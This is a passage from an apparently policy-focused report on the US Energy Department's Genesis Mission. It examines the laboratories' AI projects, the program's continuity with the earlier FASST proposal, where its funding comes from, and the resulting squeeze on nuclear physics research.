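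Idaho National Laboratory's **Prometheus** project has the most ambitious targets. Idaho is working with Oak Ridge, Argonne, Sandia and outside partners to use AI agents to coordinate a new reactor's engineering, licensing, manufacturing and construction. The agents run simulations with established nuclear software and draw on decades of research data. Idaho hopes to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster, so that the industry can halve the time needed to deploy a reactor. DOE has not published results to compare with these goals. Regulators will still have to review each application, however quickly the agents prepare it.

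Los Alamos has a working system called URSA, a group of AI agents that divide up a research task. One agent might plan the work while others search for papers, write and run code, or revise the hypothesis. The laboratory has used URSA to look for new materials and to design the tiny fuel capsules for laser fusion experiments, and has adapted it for the Platform. DOE does not report whether the materials or capsules were better than those scientists designed without it.

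The clearest numbers are for MALA, Sandia's software for predicting how electrons behave in a material. The standard method requires so much computation that it can normally handle only a few hundred atoms. MALA learns from these calculations to make predictions for much larger systems. Researchers have used it on more than 100,000 atoms, and for a system of 2,000 atoms it was over 5,000 times faster than the standard method. But MALA won a technology award in 2023, two years before Trump created the Genesis Mission. The mission's contribution would be to make the software available to more people through the Platform, which it has not yet done.

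Brookhaven's work is at an earlier stage. By February its staff had trained a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics using data from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, and they reported that it followed the kind of scaling law Gil was looking for. The laboratory was also using its accelerator data to build a prototype of the full Platform.

### How the NNSA uses Genesis

The NNSA's part of the mission is mostly to use AI to design and maintain nuclear weapons and to detect nuclear threats. One week after Trump signed the order, the NNSA published a request for information called "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". The agency asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and others about building and running AI on classified systems, preparing data, improving models, and working with outside partners. It said it wanted to develop weapons faster and strengthen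 its work against nuclear proliferation.

The request is the main public evidence of the NNSA's plans for classified AI computing. The agency did not name a new computer, a budget or a completion date when it announced the request, so it was still exploring its options. It also wanted to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering" but did not explain how the models would improve themselves. The phrase could mean something as ordinary as models that staff regularly retrain on new test data.

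Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, introduced the 2024 House bill on AI at the Energy Department while in Congress. His support for AI at the laboratories therefore predates Genesis, which is a small but direct link between the two periods.

In June 2026 the NNSA announced **Aires Tide**, an experimental flight test vehicle that the three weapons laboratories developed with the agency's Kansas City plant, using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. In May the team dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah, and the NNSA (2026) called both tests successful. The agency said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing.

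It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI. 3D printing can save a lot of time and money by itself, and the NNSA did not publish the cost of a comparable vehicle or separate the effects of the two technologies. The flight tests came only six months after the Genesis order, so some of the work may have started earlier. The designers used two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, that were running before the mission began.

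Five of the 26 challenges deal directly with nuclear weapons, proliferation or nuclear emergencies. None of them covers the testing of companies' AI models for nuclear risks, which NSM-25 had required.

### The July summit and the August deadline

DOE held a Genesis summit in Washington on July 22, 2026, the same day as the project awards. The mission also expanded that day to more than 15 federal agencies, with new challenges in areas such as healthcare and infrastructure. The administration put the agencies' combined commitments at over $5 billion (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). In June, DOE had signed a $1 billion partnership with Japan.

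The Platform was the summit's main attraction. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that DOE showed a video of it after several delays, and that some people were disappointed the demonstration was prerecorded. The video showed a "Model Access Gateway", where researchers can choose and use a commercial AI model without going through a purchasing process. The Platform would also offer simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools that users could connect to their own software.

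One of the most useful features may be the shared login, which lets researchers from a laboratory, university or company use an account from their own institution. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, said this had been both a technical and an administrative problem, which staff had spent several months on. The 17 laboratories have different contractors and security rules, so a shared login is progress towards a shared system.

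The Platform's "initial operating capability" was due on August 21. The term usually means that people can start using an unfinished system in a limited form. A recorded video alone would not prove that they could, but DOE promised access to all the winning teams and later reported that researchers were using the Platform to work on the challenges. More than 450 people attended a Genesis hackathon, where they made what DOE called a "strong starting point" for moving their research onto the Platform. So by the autumn the Platform probably had users, many of whom were only beginning to work out how to use it.

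The order also asked for a demonstration on at least one of the challenges. Aires Tide is the best candidate. One challenge is to shorten the time between designing and producing new weapons systems, and the NNSA called the vehicle "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". But that was a month before the summit, and the work seems to have relied mainly on the weapons laboratories' own computers. DOE does not appear to have announced that either Aires Tide or the July video met the August requirement.

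The department probably met the deadline in a loose sense, partly because the secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" the capability, and only if money was available. A stricter test would be for an outside team to take one problem through the whole cycle of data, model, agent and automated laboratory on the shared system, and there is no public example of that yet. The robotic part is still at an early stage. In October, DOE announced $30 million over three years for four laboratory-led testbeds, which will develop robotics and automation for other laboratories to reuse (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026).

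### Are 26 challenges too many?

IFP, which supports the mission, argues that DOE has taken on too much. The order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but IFP notes that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". With fewer goals, each would get more money and attention, and Congress could more easily see what it was paying for. IFP cites Janelia, a nonprofit research campus with an annual budget of about $100 million, which plans to focus entirely on using AI to understand the brain of one species of small, transparent fish.

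IFP also thinks DOE is trying to do two different jobs. A team that wants to clean up nuclear waste with AI needs the experts and records at a few sites. A general Platform for scientists has to work across all the laboratories, including for people whose research is unrelated to the challenges. Doing both at once would be difficult even with more money. DOE added to the confusion in March, when it invited applications in 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

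The department could not freely choose the number, because the order required at least 20. Starting with many small projects is also reasonable when nobody knows where AI will help most. DOE could use the Phase I awards to find out, then concentrate its money on the best teams. Gil's interest in scaling laws suggests he has something like this in mind.

But that strategy only works if DOE is willing to drop the weaker challenges, which would be politically awkward. Each laboratory specializes in different subjects, and members of Congress defend the laboratories in their own states. In July the mission added challenges from other agencies without announcing that it would drop any of the original 26.

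IFP's request for measurable goals is harder to answer. Even the overall aim of doubling scientific productivity depends on how one measures productivity, and the number of papers could double without science getting better. In October DOE announced a "metascience" initiative, meaning research on how science works, to help achieve that aim. The initiative would have been more useful at the start, because the department now needs a reliable estimate of how productive research was before Genesis began.

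### Gil's account after one year

Gil has consistently presented AI as a tool for scientists. In February he complained to FedScoop that people discussing Genesis were "overly centric on the AI", and he thought laboratory staff were enthusiastic because he had asked them to start from their own fields. He had drawn a similar lesson from DOE's exascale program, which he thought had succeeded technically but with too little attention to what physicists, chemists and biologists would do with the machines.

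In the same interview he promised "quite a lot of results this year", including progress on AI supercomputers, software, agents and data, as well as applications in science and engineering. By November he could point to a working version of the software and nearly 300 research teams. He had less to show for the scientific applications, which is unsurprising because DOE had chosen most of the teams only in July. On the anniversary, DOE described the first year as a time for building "capabilities, partnerships, and national community".

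*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil now describes his aim as an "Internet of Science" and that he rejected claims that his office was diverting research money to Genesis. In February he had compared the mission to a table with four legs: a clear purpose, a team, infrastructure and a budget. He declined at the time to say how much the whole program would cost. At the end of the first year, he expressed more public concern about the budget than about the other three, and *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that he had been making his case to Congress for months.

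He has also acknowledged that the executive order alone will not protect the program. In June he told Axios that Genesis needed more research funding from Congress and a bipartisan law making the mission permanent if it was to survive future political changes.

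## How much of the Genesis Mission comes from earlier programs?

Much of the technical plan for Genesis is older than the mission. In November 2025 the Department of Energy traced Genesis to Trump's own AI order and action plan, but laboratory scientists had been working on several of its main ideas for years. The day after Trump signed the Genesis order, Hendrix (2025) noted in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* that FASST had also promised to coordinate the laboratories and their supercomputers and to combine their datasets.

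### FASST and Genesis side by side

The FASST phrases in this table come from the Department of Energy's July 2024 announcement and, in the last row, from Stevens's slides. The Genesis phrases come from the order in the Federal Register.

| Element | FASST (2024) | Genesis order (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Make DOE's scientific data "AI-ready" | Use "Federal scientific datasets", including other agencies' | Carried over and widened |
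| Computing | Build "highly energy efficient AI supercomputers" | Combine laboratory machines with "secure cloud-based AI computing environments" | Changed |
| Models | "Trustworthy foundation AI models" | "Domain-specific foundation models", with AI agents | Carried over, with more emphasis on agents |
| Applications | Examples such as batteries, smart grids and fusion | At least 20 "challenges of national importance" | Changed |
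| Safety | "Safety, security, trustworthiness, and privacy" | Rules on classification, privacy, cybersecurity and vetting users | Security and privacy carried over, the rest dropped |
| Partnerships | "Academic and industry partners" | The same groups, with "standardized partnership frameworks" | Carried over in more detail |
| Leadership | DOE | DOE, with "general leadership" from the president's science adviser | Changed |
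| Stated purpose | "Harness AI for the public good" | Further "America's technological dominance" | Changed |
| Deadlines | None in the roadmap | Six main deadlines within a year | New |
| Advice on regulating AI | DOE as a "trusted neutral party" | No equivalent | Dropped |

The largest technical change is in computing. Stevens wanted the Department of Energy (DOE) to deploy its own AI machines, while Genesis relies more on companies. In slides from March 2026, DOE lists three new systems it is building through partnerships: Lux with the chip designer AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and NVIDIA. DOE says the support that partners promised in July 2026 includes computing credits, cloud services and access to commercial models. This is closer to what the software association SIIA recommended in 2024 than to what Stevens outlined.

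### Where the first $320 million came from

DOE announced its first Genesis awards on December 10, 2025, 16 days after Trump signed the order. That is far too little time to invite proposals, review them and choose winners. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) credits the funding to Trump's "Working Families Tax Cut", another name for the July 2025 budget law, and to other appropriations. Zhang noticed that some of the competitions had opened in 2024, and the notice numbers link two groups of awards to Biden's last weeks in office.

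The Department of Energy (DOE) opened the larger competition on December 19, 2024. It invited the laboratories to propose research institutes under Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC), a program that helps scientists make better use of supercomputers. DOE's *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC) Institutes* (2024) offered $75 million over five years for two to four institutes. AI was one of many subjects, along with linear algebra and energy-efficient computing. DOE eventually chose three institutes under the same notice number, for $78.8 million. Lawrence Livermore leads one on mathematical software, Pacific Northwest leads one on using machine learning in science, and Argonne leads one on AI, computer science and data.

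The other competition opened on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. It offered $40 million for SciDAC projects in chemistry, materials and related fields. Applicants had to choose one of three topics, two of which were about AI: foundation models and "reliable and explainable" AI. Graf (2025), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, explained the rules to applicants in a webinar on January 30, after Trump took office.

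The new administration amended the Department of Energy's notice, *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC)* (2025), removing both references to diversity, equity and inclusion and a requirement that applicants submit plans for inclusive research. The amendment also updated the security rules. It kept the scientific topics and a passage about "a secure and sustainable clean energy future", which suggests that the editing was quick and fairly narrow.

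The Department of Energy (2025) chose five projects to receive $47.6 million in total. A Lawrence Berkeley team will use foundation models to direct AI agents that look for new materials, and a Sandia team will use interpretable AI to study the microscopic structure of materials. Judging by their titles, the other three mostly simulate quantum effects in molecules and materials, so DOE seems to have counted some fairly traditional supercomputing research as an investment in AI.

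The two groups total $126.4 million, about two fifths of the $320 million. DOE had planned to spend $115 million on them before the Genesis announcement, so the new name made little difference to their size. SciDAC dates from 2001, and DOE would probably have held these competitions even without the FASST proposal, so they aren't evidence that FASST survived either.

The American Science Cloud and a consortium called ModCon received another $70 million through competitions that opened under Trump. The rest is harder to trace. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, lists $87 million for "AI investments" and $30 million for research at the laboratories' user facilities but does not give the history of either.

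### The American Science Cloud

The American Science Cloud is the part of the Genesis Platform that gives researchers access to data, models and computers at different laboratories. Congress defined it in the July 2025 budget law. On August 22, three months before the Genesis order, DOE invited laboratories to build it and gave them 24 days to reply.

Such a short deadline was realistic partly because DOE already had a plan for connecting its facilities, called Integrated Research Infrastructure (IRI). A scientist using an X-ray source at one laboratory may need a supercomputer at another to analyze the images before her time on the instrument runs out. To do this, she may need two accounts, reserved computing time and special software to move the data. IRI's planners wanted to make such work routine. DOE published a first blueprint in 2021 and a more detailed design in 2023.

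The Department of Energy's *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (2025) required applicants to base their management plan on IRI's "concept and framework" and to include the High Performance Data Facility, a project already under way at the Jefferson and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories to store and share scientific data. By March 2026 the staff designing that facility were concentrating on data services for the Science Cloud. In slides from that month, DOE said that the Science Cloud "builds on" IRI and listed 17 initial infrastructure partners, including the supercomputing centers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley and the high-speed network that connects the laboratories.

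The older design also influenced how the Science Cloud works. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* explains that the cloud "federates rather than centralizes". Each laboratory keeps its own machines and data, and a common system of identities and rules lets users work across them. An AI model can then run near the instrument that produces the data, so researchers don't have to copy everything to one place.

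The Science Cloud adds a catalog of AI models, tools for adapting them, and agents that can run a series of tasks on different machines. These additions are substantial, but the basic idea of connecting the laboratories came from IRI. FASST would also have used IRI, since Stevens included it in his 2024 diagram of the program.

### ModCon and the models

ModCon, short for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, is more closely connected to FASST. DOE invited proposals for it on the same day as it did for the Science Cloud, with $30 million for two years, and chose a team led by Stevens, one of FASST's designers.

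The consortium is working on several problems that Stevens raised in 2024, including slow data preparation. *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes one ModCon team that sets standards for AI-ready data and matches people who need data with facilities that can supply it. Another team runs experiments to measure how much AI speeds up research, then trains laboratory staff in the methods that work. A third handles intellectual property and helps companies join.

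But ModCon is much smaller than the FASST plan. Its $30 million would come to $7,500 a year for each of the 2,000 extra staff that Stevens thought FASST would need. The money is for tools that many teams can share, and DOE planned a separate competition for teams to build the scientific models. It also discouraged laboratories from writing new software "from scratch" where good open-source versions existed.

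The goal of "self-improving" models comes from the 2025 budget law and was not in Stevens's 2024 sketch. DOE expected these models to reason about a scientific field, analyze its data and perhaps control experiments. By March 2026, ModCon had a team working on AI self-improvement, although the slides give only the team's name.

### Older projects behind the 26 challenges

IFP found that the 26 Genesis challenges are "largely drawn from existing research projects" at the laboratories. For instance, the nuclear energy challenge builds on Idaho National Laboratory's computer models of reactors, and the grid challenge builds on simulations at the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

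In March 2026, before choosing the winners of its main Genesis competition, DOE listed ten projects in its slides under the heading "Work Has Already Started". They included Idaho's Prometheus reactor project, a foundation model for images from X-ray and neutron facilities, AI agents for the power grid, and an effort to automate particle accelerators. Some may have begun with the December awards, so the list alone does not show how old each project is.

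A comparison with the 11 foundation models in Stevens's sketch gives a better idea of what the two programs have in common.

| Model in the FASST sketch | Closest Genesis topic |
|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | Manufacturing and industrial productivity |
| Biological systems | Biotechnology |
| Carbon management | None |
| Clean energy systems | None for solar, wind or hydrogen |
| Computational intelligence | Quantum algorithms, a partial match |
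| Environmental sciences | Water prediction, a partial match |
| High-energy and particle physics | Particle accelerators, and unifying physics |
| Knowledge integration | Scientific reasoning, a topic in the 2026 competition but not one of the 26 challenges |
| Materials and chemical sciences | Materials design |
| Nuclear security, including reactors | Nuclear energy and several security challenges |
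| Smart grid and infrastructure | Electric grid |

Nine of the 11 models have at least a partial match. These matches are limited evidence of copying, because both lists had to cover the laboratories' work. Anyone planning AI for DOE would probably include materials, nuclear energy and particle physics. The two models without a match are more informative, because the laboratories had experts in both subjects.

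### Who stayed and who left

Stevens is the clearest personal link between the programs, but several less prominent people also worked on AI or IRI under both presidents. Hal Finkel, who manages computing research at the Office of Science, moderated the January 2025 webinar for the SciDAC competition and was the department's contact for ModCon seven months later. Benjamin Brown helped write the 2023 IRI design and was later one of the two contacts for the Science Cloud. He works for DOE itself, so the continuity extended beyond the laboratories' contractors.

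The Department of Energy chose Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge to lead the Science Cloud. The award list also includes leaders at Fermilab, Jefferson and Lawrence Berkeley, but does not show whether any of them worked on FASST.

The political leaders changed completely. Wright replaced Jennifer Granholm, who had promoted FASST with her deputy, David Turk. Gil joined the government in September 2025, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. DOE had invited proposals for the Science Cloud and ModCon in August, so Gil took over work that other officials had started.

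Gil has still changed how the department manages the work. In December 2025 he told Congress that he met all 17 laboratory directors every week to check progress, and that a team from across the laboratories was building the foundations of the Platform. FASST had not reached a stage that required such close supervision.

These names show that some experienced people stayed, but not how many. The department lost many staff in 2025, and there is no public list of who worked on FASST to compare with the Genesis teams.

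### What happened to trustworthy AI?

FASST's planners used "trustworthy" to cover several things. In its September slides, the Department of Energy (2024) describes the whole initiative as a way to advance "safe, secure, trustworthy AI". Stevens more specifically wanted models that obeyed the laws of physics, gave reproducible results, explained their reasoning, protected restricted information and followed human values. He also asked how researchers could detect unexpected abilities in very large models.

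The Genesis order does not contain the words "safety" or "trustworthy". Its detailed security rules are mostly meant to keep unauthorized people away from data, models and computers, so a model could meet all of them and still give a scientist a confident wrong answer.

The scientific side of this work has continued under different names. DOE encouraged ModCon applicants to develop methods for explaining AI results, including their uncertainty. It also described 37 of the December 2025 awards as producing "robust, reliable, and rigorously validated" systems. By March 2026, ModCon had one team for evaluating models and another called "Safety and Security". Scientists need this work whatever it is called, because an unreliable model wastes their time and could damage equipment.

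It is less clear whether anyone in Genesis studies the wider dangers that Stevens discussed. DOE's slides do not describe the safety team's work, which might be mostly ordinary cybersecurity. Members of Congress asked Gil in December about AI agents acting without limits and about adversaries copying the models. He promised to do "a tremendous amount to protect what we're creating", but said the failure he worried about most was moving too slowly. Stevens's question about unexpected abilities is arguably more important for models that are supposed to improve themselves.

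FASST's role in AI governance is less visible in the Genesis Mission. Lockwood, who was skeptical about some of FASST, considered governance its most compelling part. Stevens wanted DOE to advise the government on regulation, but the Genesis order does not give it that job. Laboratory staff could still advise regulators if asked, but this is no longer one of the program's stated aims.

### Clean energy and climate

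Stevens's slides gave FASST three broad areas: discovery science, the "energy transition" and national security. Genesis has the same three, except that "American energy dominance" has replaced the energy transition. Stevens had proposed one model for solar, wind, hydrogen and energy storage, and another for carbon capture and storage, but none of Genesis's 26 challenges is mainly about any of these subjects.

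The administration dropped the goal of moving to cleaner energy, but several low-carbon technologies that could help with it still have a prominent place. Nuclear power and fusion each have their own challenge, and geothermal energy shares one with oil and gas. Researchers who study solar cells or batteries might also be able to apply under materials design.

Climate research has a less obvious replacement in Genesis, a challenge called "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy". Stevens had set aside 90 trillion tokens for climate data, 9 percent of his total, and his environmental model would have helped scientists assess climate risks and ways to reduce them. According to IFP's summary, the Genesis challenge's models will learn from observations of the atmosphere and land to predict clouds, water flows and the wider water cycle, all of which climate scientists work on.

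In August 2026, the Department of Energy's biological and environmental research program selected projects on the water challenge, according to the department's *2026 Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The department's slides from March even mention climate modeling as a use for AI that incorporates the laws of physics. So at least some of the science could continue under a title that fits the administration's priorities.

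The title could still change the research. A team predicting how much water a power plant will have next summer needs much of the same physics as a team studying the climate in 2080, but the two would test different things and give their results to different people. The challenge list doesn't mention Stevens's plans to study climate risks or mitigation. The program appears to have dropped those aims, though individual researchers may still pursue them with other funding.

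### Is Genesis FASST under another name?

The claim that Genesis is a renamed FASST has some basis. Both programs combine scientific data, supercomputers, foundation models and automated experiments, and Stevens has an important role in each. Genesis also replaced FASST, as Lockwood noted.

Calling Genesis a renamed FASST goes too far, mainly because FASST had no appropriation or machines of its own. The programs that Genesis took over, such as SciDAC and IRI, predate FASST and would probably have continued without either initiative. The August 2025 notices for the Science Cloud and ModCon both cite the laboratories' 2020 and 2023 reports on AI for science, but neither cites a FASST document. Officials may have wanted to avoid a Biden program's name, or they may have found the laboratory reports more useful, since the FASST roadmap contained few technical details.

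The first argument for seeing Genesis as a different program is its reach across the government. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls it "a whole-of-government initiative" that began at DOE. By FedScoop's count, 20 agencies have joined. FASST was also meant to help other agencies, but DOE never had a presidential order to bring them in. This difference is important, but it became visible only in July 2026, and some agencies may be counting work they had already planned.

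Scale is a weaker argument that Genesis is new. Genesis has done far more than FASST did, but it is smaller than the program FASST's supporters wanted. The original Senate bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for DOE, while the department's December 2025 awards and its 2026 competition together came to about $613 million, spread over several years.

Trump's personal backing probably made the biggest difference. His order gave DOE deadlines and a reason to treat many separate projects as one program, and Gil had the authority to press the laboratories for results. But DOE opened the competitions for the Science Cloud, ModCon and the SciDAC awards before Trump signed the order. Without it, the laboratories would probably still have received that $196 million, but they might not have had to make the work fit a single Platform or a common list of challenges.

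## Who pays for the Genesis Mission, and which research loses money?

The clearest new money for AI at the Energy Department is $265 million in the July 2025 budget law, which Trump signed more than four months before he created Genesis. Most of what the department has spent on Genesis since then seems to come from budgets that Congress approved for research in general. Companies and other agencies have promised much more, but those sums include computing credits and money that Congress has not yet provided.

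### Where the money comes from

| Source | Amount | Legal basis | New or moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget law, for civilian AI models | $150 million, available through September 2026 | One-time appropriation | New |
| 2025 budget law, for AI at the NNSA | $115 million | One-time appropriation | New |
| Office of Science and other DOE programs | No published total | Annual appropriations | Mostly moved |
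| Laboratory-directed research | No published total | Charges that laboratories add to the cost of their work | Moved |
| Companies | $2.5 billion by November 2026 | Agreements with partners | New to DOE, but largely in kind |
| Other federal agencies | Most of the $5 billion announced in July 2026 | Each agency's own appropriations, some of them not yet passed | Mostly unclear |

DOE has held two large funding rounds, worth $320 million in December 2025 and $294 million in 2026. IFP says the money came from a mix of the budget law, annual appropriations and laboratory-directed funds. The exact split is not public, but the budget law can have covered at most 43 percent of the $614 million total, because it provided only $265 million, including the NNSA's share.

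With the civilian $150 million no longer available for new awards, new Genesis projects now depend mainly on annual appropriations.

In July, DOE counted over $800 million in contributions from members of the Genesis consortium. By November, industry partners had committed $2.5 billion, according to Wilkinson, though the two totals may not cover the same partners. The consortium grew from about 40 organizations to about 70. Google promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits.

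In-kind contributions like these are useful because the laboratories are short of computing power, but they are hard to compare with an appropriation. A company sets the price of its own cloud credits and probably spends less than that to provide them. A laboratory also can't use the credits to pay a chemist or repair an accelerator.

### What is in the $5 billion?

The White House called the sum it announced on July 22, 2026 "Federal commitments", so the sum should not include the companies' money. It did not publish amounts for each agency. The contributions it listed included datasets and research facilities as well as research awards, so part of the total may be the estimated value of existing resources.

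A few agencies gave their own figures that week, and AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) collected them. The table is based on the assumption that they all count towards the $5 billion.

| Part | Amount | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DOE research awards | Over $250 million | Appropriated, from DOE's existing budget |
| Pentagon, fiscal year 2026 | Over $200 million | Appropriated, and "on track" for commitment |
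| Pentagon, fiscal year 2027 | Over $1.3 billion | Planned, since Congress had not passed the budget |
| NASA | Over $100 million over a few years | An estimate by NASA's administrator |
| Everything else | About $3.1 billion | No public breakdown |

Congress had already appropriated about 9 percent of the $5 billion, or $450 million. Another 28 percent was planned, and the remaining 63 percent could be either. The $450 million was redirected or relabeled almost by definition, since Congress provided it before the mission expanded and apparently without naming Genesis. No one can say exactly how much of the total is relabeled, because that depends on what each agency would have spent on AI without Genesis.

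*Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) described the announcement as part of an effort to reshape how the government spends its science budget. UIDP, which promotes research partnerships between universities and companies, wrote that it was not yet clear where the money would come from.

The Pentagon's $1.3 billion is the largest amount from a named funder, more than five times what DOE put into the July awards. If Congress provides it, the military could become a bigger funder of Genesis than DOE, which runs the program. Some of this money will probably pay for the Pentagon's own AI projects, and DOE's laboratories may receive little of it.

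### Compared with one year of FASST

The Senate bill of July 2024 would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for FASST. DOE's two Genesis rounds total $614 million, about 26 percent of that proposed annual amount.

The comparison is useful for scale, but it leaves out several things:

- **Time.** DOE will spend the $614 million over several years. The SciDAC institutes have five-year awards, and the larger projects from the 2026 competition last three. If the average award lasted three years, DOE would spend about $205 million a year, less than 9 percent of the FASST figure.
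- **What Congress actually provided.** The $2.4 billion was only a proposed authorization, and FASST never received an appropriation, so Genesis is far ahead in real money.
- **Computers and partners.** The FASST bill covered a whole program, including at least eight research centers. The $614 million does not include the companies' $2.5 billion, other agencies' spending or most of the NNSA's AI work.
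- **Work that DOE would have funded anyway.** About $126 million of the first round went to SciDAC projects whose competitions opened under Biden.
- **Later awards.** DOE's $294 million was an estimate from March. In October the department announced another $159 million for larger projects, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

The October figure is hard to reconcile with the March estimate, because adding it to the $250 million for the July winners brings the 2026 competition to at least $409 million. DOE may have found more money, or it may be counting later years of awards that Congress has yet to fund. At the higher total, the two rounds would equal about 30 percent of one year of FASST.

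### The fiscal 2026 budget

Trump's first full budget request, in 2025, would have cut the Office of Science by 14 percent, but Congress rejected the cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) dates the final law to January 23, 2026, two months after the Genesis order. The law gave the office $8.24 billion, the same as in fiscal year 2024. Congress also moved unspent money from Biden's 2021 infrastructure law, raising the total to $8.4 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*.

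Congress did not create a separate budget line for Genesis, probably more because of timing than opposition. The negotiators published their explanation of the bill on January 8, only six weeks after Trump signed the order. DOE then had a new presidential program with deadlines but no dedicated funding, so any money it spent on Genesis from its nearly flat science budget left less for other work.

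### The $1.2 billion request for AI and quantum computing

In April 2026 the administration asked for $1.2 billion for the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, mainly to run three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne (Lux, Equinox and Solstice) and upgrade the buildings and power systems around them. Some of the money would go to quantum computing. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reports that the administration wanted to take the whole sum from money Congress had set aside in the infrastructure law for hydrogen hubs, a Biden clean-energy program of regional projects to produce and use hydrogen.

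The same request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent, to $7.14 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* adds up all the offices under Gil and finds an increase of $116 million, to $8.38 billion. The total would have risen because AI and quantum computing would have gained slightly more than the Office of Science lost.

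This is the best evidence that the administration was willing to give up other research for AI. It falls short of proof, because the hydrogen money was separate and DOE could have proposed the AI office without the cuts. But the administration could also have used that money to avoid the cuts, and it chose not to.

The House responded first. In May, its appropriations committee approved a bill that would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than in 2026, according to the committee. Instead of funding the separate AI office, the House proposed $60 million for Equinox and Lux within the Office of Science's computing program, which would grow by 5 percent, the American Institute of Physics reports. The program's budget is roughly $1 billion, so the two machines would use up about the whole increase.

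The committee supported Genesis in principle but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU (2026), and for a briefing on how much future support the mission would need. Gil had declined in February to give a total cost.

The House bill would also give the NNSA's nonproliferation account $2.08 billion, 12 percent less than in 2026. That account pays the experts who test AI models for nuclear risks. Their work is a small part of the account and might not lose any funding, but they would be competing for less money just after Trump revoked the order that required the work.

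In its November draft, the Senate appropriations committee also rejected the $1.2 billion office but recommended up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. This would be much more explicit support than either chamber had given before. In 2024, when it endorsed FASST, the same committee recommended a new $100 million line for AI. The Senate figure is a ceiling, so DOE could spend less, and it would also limit how much DOE could take from other research within those offices.

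**Congress had not passed a final bill** by late November. DOE was operating under a continuing resolution that held its funding at 2026 levels until December 11. Neither chamber wants to give the AI office the $1.2 billion, so any compromise will probably put the money in DOE's older offices.

### Did nuclear physics pay for Genesis?

The loudest complaint about Genesis came from nuclear physicists. Congress gave DOE's nuclear physics program a record $866 million for fiscal year 2026, 5 percent more than in 2025, but DOE then told researchers to expect cuts of a third in most of the program's research budgets. The Division of Nuclear Physics' *Support for research in nuclear physics*, a letter to Congress from the leaders of the field's professional association, warned that more than a third of university research groups would lose their funding.

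In their letter, the physicists blamed an instruction from Congress to prioritize running nuclear physics facilities, which DOE had interpreted in a way that left less money for researchers. They also blamed the lack of a dedicated appropriation for Genesis. They wrote that they were excited about using AI.

DOE's own figures make the first explanation plausible. Stephenson (2026), in *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report*, estimates that the program would divide its 2026 budget like this:

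| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running accelerators and other facilities | $481 million | 56 percent |
| Research | $210 million | 24 percent |
| Construction and equipment | $175 million | 20 percent |

Facilities and construction are hard to cut quickly, and Congress had asked DOE to protect operations. Research grants are easier to cut because many come up for renewal each year.

There is also good evidence for the second explanation. Stephenson describes the $294 million Genesis competition as using "prior and current fiscal year funds". The Office of Science ran it with five other DOE offices, including those for nuclear energy, electricity and environmental cleanup. Lockwood understood that DOE had taken the money from its programs' research budgets, "recolored" it as Genesis and invited the programs to compete to get it back. His account fits the department's description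 of the funding, though he is not a DOE budget official.

Nuclear physics' contribution is much harder to estimate. A third of its $210 million research budget is $70 million. If all of that had gone to the competition, a program with about a tenth of the Office of Science's money would have paid for nearly a quarter of it. That share seems too large, especially with five other offices involved. Genesis probably caused some of the squeeze, and the cost of running and building facilities caused much of the rest.

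The $210 million doesn't settle the matter either, because it may include research money that the program set aside for Genesis. If so, ordinary grants could have shrunk even if the research line did not fall.

Physicists could win some of the money back, because two of the 26 challenges concern particle accelerators and fundamental physics. But the new awards are a poor substitute for a regular grant. A Phase I project pays a team between $500,000 and $750,000 but lasts only nine months, and a doctoral student usually needs support for several years. A group that studies rare nuclear decays also may not have a good AI project to propose.

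Particle physics has a smaller version of the same problem. Particle physics and a separate accelerator research program together lost about 1 percent of their funding in 2026. The particle physics budget rose from $1.225 billion in 2025 to $1.235 billion in 2026, but that year it absorbed the accelerator program, which had received $27 million in 2025 (Rameika, 2026, *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*). The 2025 budget law helped somewhat, since the money it gave particle physics went entirely to research.

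The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the Office of Science, wants Congress to raise the office's research funding by 16 percent. The coalition says even that would only bring it "closer to" its 2024 level. The office's total budget has grown slightly since 2024, so research now gets a smaller share, though Genesis may be responsible for only part of that change.

### The proposed cuts began before Genesis

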